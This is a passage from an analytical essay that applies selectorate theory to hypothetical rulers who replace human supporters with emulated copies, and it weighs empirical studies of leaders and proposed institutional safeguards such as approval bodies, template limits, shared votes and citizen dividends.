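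The earlier calculations assumed a ruler who keeps as much as possible. We can solve the same equations for a ruler who wants nothing personally, pays the supporters just enough to keep them loyal and spends the rest on public goods such as roads and clinics. The supporters use these too, so this ruler can pay them less. The table compares the two rulers when copies earn 100,000 crowns a round, nobody pays tax and there is no threat of revolt.

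| Essential supporters (W) | Units of public goods from a selfish ruler | Units from a generous ruler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 463 | 497 | 34 |
| 300 | 156 | 481 | 325 |
| 3 | 2 | 399 | 397 |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Which of the two rulers is in charge hardly matters to the public when there are 5,000 essential supporters, but when there are three, the public gets either almost nothing or most of what a democracy would provide, depending on which one rules.

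The gap widens mainly because the selfish ruler provides much less to the public with fewer essential supporters. The generous ruler cannot provide much more, since the revenue buys at most 500 units. If the two kinds of ruler were equally common, the public would get 480 units on average with 5,000 essential supporters, about 320 with 300 and about 200 with three. We should therefore expect copying key supporters to make the average ruler worse for the public and to increase the differences between rulers considerably.

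The public gains when a generous ruler removes the last three supporters, because even a generous ruler has to pay them about 20,000 crowns a round. A well-meaning ruler could believe that removing them was a public service.

### Public-spirited rulers

In the same talk, Bueno de Mesquita divides rulers with small coalitions into three kinds. Some steal, like Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. Others are civic-minded and have good ideas for making a country prosper, like Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping in China. The rest are civic-minded but have bad ideas, like Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana and Gamal Abdel Nasser in Egypt. He thinks people who admire autocracy remember the successes and forget the others.

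Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping ruled China very differently, though the size of the coalition changed little between them. Both chose policies that kept them in power. Mao forced farmers into collectives and launched the Cultural Revolution, while Deng moved the country towards markets. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) put China's growth at 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death.

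Good intentions are therefore not enough, and obedient copies could carry out a well-meant disaster even more thoroughly than human officials.

### What happens when leaders die

Differences in economic growth between leaders may have little to do with the leaders. For example, a recession can force a leader out, which makes it look as if the leader caused the recession. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, from natural causes or in accidents. The economy had no obvious influence on when these leaders died.

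For each death, they compared growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same countries. The size of the changes implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50% richer after 20 years than it would have been under an average autocrat. The effect was particularly strong for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died, so the study is evidence that autocrats differ in their effect on growth, not that they are usually bad for it.

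Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report a similar pattern in their own data. Coalition size had no significant effect on average growth, but growth fluctuated much more in countries with small coalitions, especially when the leader changed.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used another method on data from 1876 to 2010. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping each leader's tenure the same length, and checked whether the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. Leaders accounted for about 23% of the variation in growth in countries that were always autocracies, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The figure was 26% in countries that switched between autocracy and democracy. In lasting democracies, they found little evidence of any effect.

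Berry and Fowler suggest that these results may arise because democracies choose leaders of more similar quality, rather than because democracies restrain their leaders. In that case, an elected leader who later escaped all restraint might be more predictable than a general who seized power.

Hereditary monarchs are useful here because nobody chose them for their ability. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, studies 339 European monarchs from 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. A historian had rated the monarchs' intelligence, but a successful reign might have influenced the ratings. The paper therefore uses inbreeding, which lowered rulers' ability in ways nobody at the time understood, to estimate the effect of ability.

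When monarchs had few limits on their power, a one-standard-deviation increase in their ability expanded the state's territory by about 14% and its urban population by about 16%, but ability made almost no difference when the limits were substantial. In England, for example, the monarch's ability stopped mattering after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger.

A larger territory was a success for the monarch, but not necessarily for the people who lived there, and not for the neighbour who lost the land. Studies of modern leaders have a similar limitation, because a ruler can be good for growth and still torture opponents. This is fairly good evidence that unconstrained rulers differ more in their effects than constrained ones, but only indirect evidence about how many would be predatory.

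It is also hard to tell which rulers are good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much each of 650 leaders contributed to growth, and could distinguish the contribution from zero for only about 45. Average growth during a leader's time in office was almost useless for judging the leader, because luck and lasting features of the country mattered so much. The quality of leaders varied more in autocracies, but growth there was also more erratic, so good autocrats were no easier to identify. Officials deciding whether to trust a ruler with copies could therefore learn little from a few years of prosperity.

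Copies could make it matter more who the ruler is. Jones and Olken found that leaders had no effect in the poorest countries, and suggest that weak governments there may have been unable to carry out their leaders' plans. A ruler with thousands of capable copies would not have this problem. Rulers might differ less in competence, since any of them could copy a good economist, so more of the remaining difference would come from what they wanted.

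### Whether great wealth would make a ruler generous

If copies made a ruler rich enough, the ruler could treat the public well while giving up almost nothing. Even a ruler who cared very little about the public might think that worthwhile.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on the ruler running out of better uses for the money. Even a ruler with as many palaces as one person can enjoy could always start more copies, build more weapons or launch more spacecraft. Looking after people might not stay cheap either. Copies need electricity and land for data centres, and if their demand raised the price of both, housing and feeding the population would cost more as the ruler grew richer.

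Great wealth is also a stronger reason to expect good hospitals than to expect a free press, because a free press threatens the ruler even if it costs little.

Leopold II is a discouraging precedent. Bueno de Mesquita describes how the king became very rich from the Congo, but he still did not stop the forced labour that produced his wealth.

### Whether rival states would restrain the ruler

A ruler who treats a country badly may weaken it and lose to a rival. Root's *Political Virtue and Economic Leadership* compares Lee Kuan Yew with Marcos and looks for the source of their incentives in how vulnerable their countries were and how few resources they had. Singapore was small and had few natural resources, so its leaders had strong reason not to waste its people's talents. This explanation of Lee's success does not depend entirely on his character.

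Hanson makes a more general version of the argument on Overcoming Bias. A totalitarian government has to pay for spies, limit useful news and stop people from meeting, all of which reduce what the country produces. Contact with other countries also lets people escape, plan with outsiders or discover that life is better elsewhere. Hanson thinks these problems helped bring down many totalitarian governments.

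But competition protects only those who help the state compete. Singapore needed capable human workers, just as the European states that von Knebel describes needed willing soldiers. If copies did both jobs, a threat from a rival would give the ruler a reason to improve data centres rather than schools. A reader replying to Hanson argues that the copies would fare badly too. A landlord treats a good tenant well because finding another is expensive, but an employer could replace a copied worker immediately.

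Competition could also make rulers more reckless. Shulman warns that states might have to make risky changes to emulations, including ones that could cause insanity or alter the emulations' values, because any state that refused would fall behind. He also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find this prospect terrible, but a state populated by copies who accepted deletion might not. It could replace the copies afterwards, though not any humans still living there.

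Rivalry therefore restrains a ruler most while the ruler still needs people's work, when the public also has other protection. Rivalry would be a weak safeguard after copies had taken over the economy and the army.

### The ruler's values and the copies' consciences

Some rulers would want to treat people well even if nothing forced them to. They might also do some good that their essential supporters had prevented. For example, a ruler whose generals owned the best land could not easily give that land to poor farmers, but could after replacing the generals.

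It is uncertain whether a generous ruler of this kind would stay generous. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, torture and restrictions on the press increase the longer a leader stays in office. They attribute such declines to supporters becoming cheaper to keep, an explanation that would not apply to a ruler with no essential supporters. In a different test of whether power corrupts, Jones and Olken found that the length of a leader's time in office did not predict whether growth would improve after the leader's death. So there is some reason to worry about long rule, but no good evidence that power gradually turns generous rulers into predatory ones.

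Copied officials with a conscience could also restrain the ruler. A ruler can easily work around one stubborn human judge, but not around copies of that judge in every court.

If copies objected, the ruler could choose a different template or hide the purpose of the work. One copy could list addresses and another could schedule trucks without either knowing that the ruler planned mass arrests. Conscience would reliably restrain the ruler only if the copies who objected could not be replaced. They would then be essential supporters who wanted public goods, and the earlier calculation suggests that even three such supporters could make a ruler provide a great deal of those goods.

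Shulman recommends carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations to shape their character. This might work if people who cared about the public chose the templates, but not if a selfish ruler already controlled the scanners.

### Who would want such power

The rulers most likely to replace their supporters with copies would have to want power very much and be willing to deceive the officials they meant to replace, so they would not be typical of people in general. Someone with scruples might hesitate to deceive them and lose to an unscrupulous rival.

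Bueno de Mesquita describes a student who studied hundreds of democratic leaders and found only four who had left office without obvious pressure, two of whom went on to other very powerful jobs. This suggests that few rulers would voluntarily restore a large coalition once they no longer needed one. Leaders who cling to office are not necessarily predatory, however, since they may want to finish a good programme.

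Jones and Olken also found signs that autocrats who seized power had larger effects on growth than those who won an election or were chosen by a ruling party, although this result was much less certain. These effects could be good or bad. A ruler might also inherit the copies from the founder who installed them. An heir would not have had to deceive anyone, and could turn out kinder or much worse than the founder.

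### Orders nobody refuses and news nobody brings

Human officials can soften a ruler's orders, for example by losing an arrest warrant, and they can also change their minds. An officer may obey an order to burn a village and find the next day that he cannot do it again. If the ruler restarted a copy every night to keep its opinions from drifting, the copy would not remember burning the first village, so that memory could not lead it to refuse the next order.

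Carelessness and corruption among enforcers can also protect people. Hanson points out that lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help rebels even in a society that could read the surface thoughts of emulations. A ruler would be unlikely to copy such enforcers.

Rulers can also do great harm without meaning to. A ruler who lives on taxes will notice a failed harvest because revenue falls, but one who lives on copies' earnings could miss it until people were starving, especially if the ruler had closed the newspapers. A provincial official in an ordinary dictatorship might report the famine to protect the tax base, but an official under this ruler would not have that reason to report it.

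Copies could in principle make a ruler better informed. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how people who run as software could have copies of themselves study a question, expose the copies to different arguments and experiences, and compare their conclusions. An emulated ruler could have one copy live for a year in the poorest district and report back. This would help a ruler who wanted to govern well and lacked information, but one who did not care would have no reason to send the copy.

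### How long such rule could last

Bad autocrats eventually die, and sometimes the country improves quickly afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, and Jones and Olken report that it grew by 2.4% a year after his death in 1986. In Berry and Fowler's data, about 5.5% of leaders in lasting autocracies left office each year, or an average of roughly 18 years in power. If a bad ruler could continue indefinitely as an emulation, the country might never get a better one.

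A ruler who expected to govern for centuries would have more reason to invest in the country, as Olson argued. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite a study by Besley and Reynal-Querol, who found faster growth under hereditary leaders when constraints were weak and attributed it to longer time horizons. But a selfish ruler, however patient, would invest only in what would eventually bring a return. If copies did all the taxable work, such a ruler might invest in power stations for centuries and never in schools.

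Karnofsky thinks societies of digital people could be far more stable than any today. Digital people need not age or die, and whoever controlled their virtual environment could program it to prevent certain changes. If the ruler were about to lose power, the software could block the change or return everyone to an earlier state. Outsiders could still attack the machines running the society, but after a long expansion into space, those machines might be light years from anyone who wanted to attack them.

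Hanson objects that this treats the virtual world as separate from the work that keeps it running. Emulations would themselves maintain the computers, supply the power and write the software. If a ruler restored them all from copies saved generations ago, they would know how to work only in an economy that no longer existed. A society that kept doing this would fall behind its competitors. Hanson also expects individual emulations to have limited careers, after which younger, more flexible workers would have to replace them.

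One reply to Hanson's post suggests resetting people's minds while preserving the results of their research, which would reduce the damage. A ruler might not need to reset most people. In the invented regime, restarting the copies who commanded the army and guarded the machines could be enough, and everyone else could keep learning. The restarted copies would occasionally have to learn to use new weapons, but this would do far less damage than returning a whole economy to the past. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against a society frozen in every detail than against one where only the ruler stays the same.

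He also accepts that competition would not help against a world government, or where defence was so much easier than attack that a regime could ignore its rivals. He worries about a world government because he expects most emulations to live in one or a few huge cities, which would make one easier to establish. The disagreement is thus partly about whether competitors would survive. Shulman suggests they might not, because an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks, so even a short lead could let one state disarm the rest.

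The technology could also make good government last. Shulman notes that identical copies could enforce a liberal constitution as effectively as they could enforce a tyranny. Karnofsky suggests that a virtual environment could permanently protect certain rights or prevent any dictator from taking power, but he warns against fixing anything in place too hastily. Well-meaning founders could still be wrong about something important, and their mistake would last as long as the protection did.

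## Rules that would keep more people essential

A country can try to set rules that give any ruler, generous or not, a reason to provide for the public. Such a rule has to change at least one quantity in selectorate theory: the number of essential supporters (W), the size of the selectorate (S), the ruler's free resources, or the chance that a revolt succeeds. Somebody also has to be able to enforce the rule against the ruler.

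Many of the proposals below come from Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. Most would apply to copied people with little change. Forethought wrote them for democracies, which already have courts and parliaments that could enforce them.

### Approval by several bodies

Forethought suggests that more people should have to approve an AI research project if it uses a lot of computing power. Several people would also have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. A similar rule for copies could require a court, a parliament and an audit office to agree before anyone scans a brain, starts more than a few copies or puts copies in command of troops.

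Such bodies add to W only while the ruler still needs their permission. Because the ruler in the invented regime already had the templates, the scanner technicians were not essential, and a body that only approved scans would likewise lose its influence once the scans were made. Permission would therefore have to expire. If all three bodies had to renew their approval every month to keep the copies running, each could bring down the ruler by refusing.

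The public's gain would then depend on who could remove the members of these bodies. If three bodies of nine appointed members replaced the two key holders, and each decided by majority, the ruler would need five members of each body and five power engineers, so W would rise from seven to 20. When the model is solved again with these numbers, a ruler who lives on the copies' earnings increases public goods from four units to only 12, because 20 people are still cheap to pay.

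If one of the bodies is instead an elected parliament, about a quarter of the voters become essential, as the theorists calculated for a two-party system. In the example country, 2,500 people are then essential, and public goods rise to about 416 units.

A ruler could get around the rule by building a data centre that the three bodies did not know about. Protecting whistleblowers and sharing information with legislators from all the major parties, as Forethought proposes, would make this harder. A deadlock between the bodies could also shut down hospitals staffed by copies, giving the ruler a popular reason to abolish the rule.

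### Many templates, each free to refuse

A law could limit the share of official posts that copies of any one person may fill. With a limit of 5%, the invented regime would need at least 20 different people as templates for its 300 posts. Forethought similarly recommends that armies obtain AI systems from several independent developers, so that no single developer could corrupt them all.

However, the limit raises W only if the ruler cannot replace a template that refuses to cooperate, which requires that the other templates cannot do its work.

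Even 20 irreplaceable templates would do little for the public if all of them wanted faster computers. They would help much more if they answered to different groups. For example, each region or trade union could choose someone to be scanned and keep the right to withdraw that person's copies. The ruler would then have to satisfy those regions and unions, much as an Indian prime minister has to satisfy the patrons who deliver votes.

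*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests considering a ban on simulating living people without their consent. Consent to the scan would not be enough, because a person might agree to serve an honest government and find, as a copy, that the government had changed. So each copy would also need to be able to stop work without fear of deletion. The ruler could still start a new copy from a state saved before the objection, so other copies of that person would have to hear about the objection.

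The same paper argues for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue. A copy with its own money could pay for a computer the ruler did not control, which would make it much safer to refuse the ruler. These rights would give little protection if the ruler also controlled the courts.

Someone would also have to check that the ruler had not altered the templates. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each AI model immediately after training and storing the fingerprint in several safe places. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would work for a stored template, but a running copy changes whenever it learns, so a changed fingerprint would not show whether someone had tampered with it.

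### Copies that serve the law

Forethought proposes that AI systems should refuse to help with illegal acts, including coups, and that those used by governments should not serve a party's interests. It also wants AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Copied officials could swear a similar oath. If they kept it, the ruler would need their agreement for anything illegal, which would raise W for those orders. A revolt would also be more likely to succeed if copied soldiers refused to fire on peaceful crowds.

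The oath would not protect the public from neglect or abuse that the law allows. A ruler could legally close every clinic in the country, and one who controlled parliament could legalize mass arrests before ordering them.

Someone also has to interpret unclear laws, which Forethought considers a serious problem for AI. If AI systems followed the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers would have too much power, since they might have intentions that aren't apparent from the text. If the systems deferred completely to a committee, the committee could use them to stage a coup. If the systems interpreted the text themselves, they might act on an unforeseen loophole.

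Copies of people may be better than AI systems at recognizing when an interpretation of the law has become absurd. Human officials normally obey a supreme court, but they would probably not support one that suddenly claimed to run the government. A copied judge or general would have the same judgment. An AI developer, though, can train a system on written rules, whereas people come with their own views about which laws matter. Much would depend on who chose the people to copy, because a ruler would prefer those willing to bend the law.

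### Votes for copies

If copies are people, denying them votes would be hard to justify, but the voting rule could determine whether elections still restrain the ruler. Suppose all 10,000 residents of the example country have a vote, and the ruler starts 30,000 copies of three loyal people. If each copy has one vote, the copies have three quarters of the votes. Winning an election then takes more than 20,000 votes, and the ruler can get them all from copies running in a data centre. If each original person instead has one vote, shared with that person's copies, the three loyal people and their copies have three votes in total.

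*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), a philosophy paper, describes problems with giving each copy a vote and with giving all the copies one vote to share. In its example, a person divides into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges back into one person on Wednesday. If every copy had a vote, this person could divide before an election to make a favourite candidate win. If the copies shared one vote, those who wanted to continue separate lives would have almost no representation. They might have to merge to regain it, which could be much like dying.

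A participant in *Ideas wanted* suggests making new copies wait to vote until they have diverged from the original, much as children wait 18 years. This would prevent people from copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards. But a patient ruler could make the copies well before an election, and the wait might be short, because a copy running at ten times human speed would live through 18 years in less than two calendar years.

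Making copies share one vote stops the ruler from diluting everyone else's votes, though it does not raise W. Officials would need a reliable register of which copies came from whom. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes how hard it already is to give every real person exactly one vote online, keep out fake identities and protect voters from coercion. It reports that most specialists in voting security still recommend paper ballots cast in person.

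Copies would be even easier to coerce than people, because whoever ran the computer could watch a copy vote and restart it until it voted as they wanted. That is another reason to limit how many votes copies can have, at least while the ruler owns the machines. But such a limit would do nothing in a country where elections do not decide who governs.

### A share of the copies' income for every citizen

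A law could reduce the ruler's free resources by sending part of what the copies earn directly to citizens before the ruler receives the rest. Suppose copies earn 100,000 crowns a round, the ruler has three essential supporters, and half of the earnings go to the 10,000 residents, or five crowns each. Public goods fall from about two units to one because the ruler has less to spend, but a resident's total income rises from 1.4 crowns to about six. The ruler keeps 37,300 crowns instead of 74,600.

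The ruler could undo this by taxing the payments. Unlike wages, the payments would be the same size with or without roads, so taxing them would give the ruler no reason to build any. The citizens' share therefore needs more protection from the ruler than wages do.

Alaska has tried something similar with oil. In 1976, the year before the Trans-Alaska pipeline opened, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which saves and invests part of the state's revenue from natural resources. Residents have received an annual dividend from the fund since 1982. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund's value at $91.9 billion.

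The fund's savings have been safer than the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, leaving each resident $1,022. The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously upheld the veto a year later (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017). The court reasoned that the fund's income must go through the ordinary budget process, in which legislators choose the amount and the governor can veto it (Alaska Supreme Court, 2017).

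In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans were due $1,000 each plus a $200 energy payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). In *The Friday column*, Keithley (2026) argues for larger dividends and estimates that the formula still in state law would have paid about $3,900.

Alaska's politicians did not keep the money they cut from the dividend. The $3.8 billion that the fund sent to the state made up about two thirds of the revenue that legislators were free to allocate. Politicians who need many voters can cut a dividend, but they still have to spend the money on things voters want. A ruler with three essential supporters could make the same cut and keep the money. Alaska is good evidence that a fund can accumulate wealth for the public over decades, but it also shows the risk of relying on an ordinary law to pay that wealth out.

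### Posts that only humans may hold

The most direct way to keep people essential is to reserve some posts for them. The refusal test identifies which posts matter. Humans would gain a veto if they held command of the palace guard or control of the copies' keys, but not from a ceremonial post such as poet laureate. Forethought suggests putting junior human officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted a large force would have to persuade many officers. It also proposes a human-controlled off-switch for these weapons that works without the AI's cooperation.

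Forethought more tentatively suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could then put down an uprising, which could make a revolt more likely to succeed. In the earlier example with taxes, a revolt against a ruler with three essential supporters had a 17% chance of success, so people did not rebel. If human soldiers' reluctance to shoot raised that chance to 50% whatever the ruler did, the ruler would have to provide about 330 units of public goods instead of 176 to keep people content. The public would gain far more from this than from a few extra officials with a veto. But a ruler could evade the rule by calling the protesters foreign invaders.

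Humans in important posts also connect the ruler to the rest of society. Selectorate theory usually leaves out churches, unions and other associations, but *The political power of civil society* (Desierto and Koyama, 2026) includes them. In its model, protests make it more expensive for the ruler to pay the coalition. If protests add a fifth to the cost of giving supporters 25,000 crowns, the ruler has to find another 5,000. If the ruler can't afford this, some supporters defect.

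Protests in this model can remove a ruler only by making supporters defect. They have no effect when W is zero, because the ruler has no supporters who could defect. They work best when the same organisation includes both essential supporters and ordinary citizens. Desierto and Koyama give the example of the Catholic Church in the Philippines, whose members included both protesters and political insiders when Ferdinand Marcos fell in 1986. They say the Arab Spring protests did not cause similar defections, but this fits Egypt badly, because its generals let Hosni Mubarak fall.

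A few historical cases cannot establish the theory, but if it is right, 12 power engineers who belong to a large union would probably protect the public better than 12 who live in a guarded compound. But a ruler would have reason to choose engineers with few friends. Reserving posts for people would also cost money if copies did the work better, and a country with a dangerous rival might decide it could not afford to.

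### Why the rules must come first

A ruler can keep a human council and stop listening to it. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, model when such bodies limit dictators. The ruler promises allies a share of the revenue, but only the ruler knows how much there is. If the ruler claims the treasury is empty, the allies cannot tell whether this is true, and they can punish a lie only by rebelling. If a council can inspect the accounts, the allies do not have to rebel in every bad year, which benefits the ruler too. But the council works only while the allies could overthrow a ruler who ignored it.

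Suppose that governing a country takes 60% of the power, and the ruler controls 20%. The ruler needs allies with another 40%, and outsiders hold the remaining 40%. To govern without the ruler, the outsiders need another 20%, so allies with half of the allies' total power would have to join them. If copies raise the ruler's own share to 30%, the ruler needs allies with only 30%, and allies with two thirds of that power would have to defect. At a 40% share, every ally would have to defect. Above 40%, nobody can form a government without the ruler, although the ruler still needs some allies until the share reaches 60%. The allies could therefore lose their ability to replace the ruler while they still had important jobs.

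The Politburo, the Soviet Union's main decision-making body, shows how little formal rules can mean after such a change. According to Boix and Svolik, its rules stayed much the same after Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, but Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without records. The rules mattered again as his health failed between 1950 and 1952, when the other leaders began meeting without him about 40 times a year, with a fixed membership and agendas.

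Dictators can benefit from accepting limits. In Boix and Svolik's data on dictatorships since 1950, leaders with a legislature lasted about 8.5 years on average and those without one about 6.1. After allowing for other differences, leaders with a legislature faced about one-eighth the risk of a coup. Rulers who already felt secure may have been more willing to allow a legislature, so the real benefit could be smaller. A ruler whose copies prevented coups would have less to gain from one.

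The source of a country's income may matter too. A dictatorship with varied exports had about a one in eight chance of creating a legislature in a given year, compared with one in 28 if it exported a single product. An economy that depended on a few data centres might resemble the single-product one. But oil exports made no clear difference, which weakens the comparison.

Meng and Paine find in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels tend to last. Rebel leaders have to give their commanders real control of troops to win a long war, so a later promise to share power is believable. A ruler who fills the army with copies never has to hand over that control.

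Supporters who want rules should therefore insist on them while the ruler still needs their help to build the scanners and data centres. If the 300 officials in the invented regime waited until copies commanded the army, they would have nobody to enforce the rules. The public would benefit if the officials secured the rules in time, even if the officials cared only about their own jobs.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks this would be harder if the safeguards were already familiar and barely reduced productivity. It also thinks leaders have reason to agree to safeguards while they do not yet know who will end up in control. Human emulation is probably decades away, but governments may need similar rules for AI much sooner. If those rules covered any software that holds an official post, they would already apply when copied people began to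 hold such posts.

| Rule | Quantity it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several bodies must keep renewing approval for copies | Raises W, by a lot only if voters can remove the members | The ruler appoints the members or runs copies in secret |
| Many templates, each free to refuse | Raises W if the templates cannot replace one another; otherwise the spares enlarge S | Templates may want only private rewards |
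| Copies serve the law | Raises W for illegal orders, and the chance that a revolt succeeds | The ruler may control the law or choose compliant templates |
| One vote per original person, shared among copies | Stops the ruler from diluting the voters in W | Underrepresents copies who live separate lives, and needs a reliable register |
| One vote per copy | Enlarges S and W on paper only | Whoever runs the machines can create voters |
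| Citizens receive part of the copies' income | Reduces free resources | The ruler can cut the payments or tax them back |
| Humans hold the posts with a veto | Raises W, and the chance that a revolt succeeds | The ruler can move the real power elsewhere |
| Associations include both essential supporters and ordinary citizens | Makes supporters more likely to defect during protests | Has no effect once W is zero |
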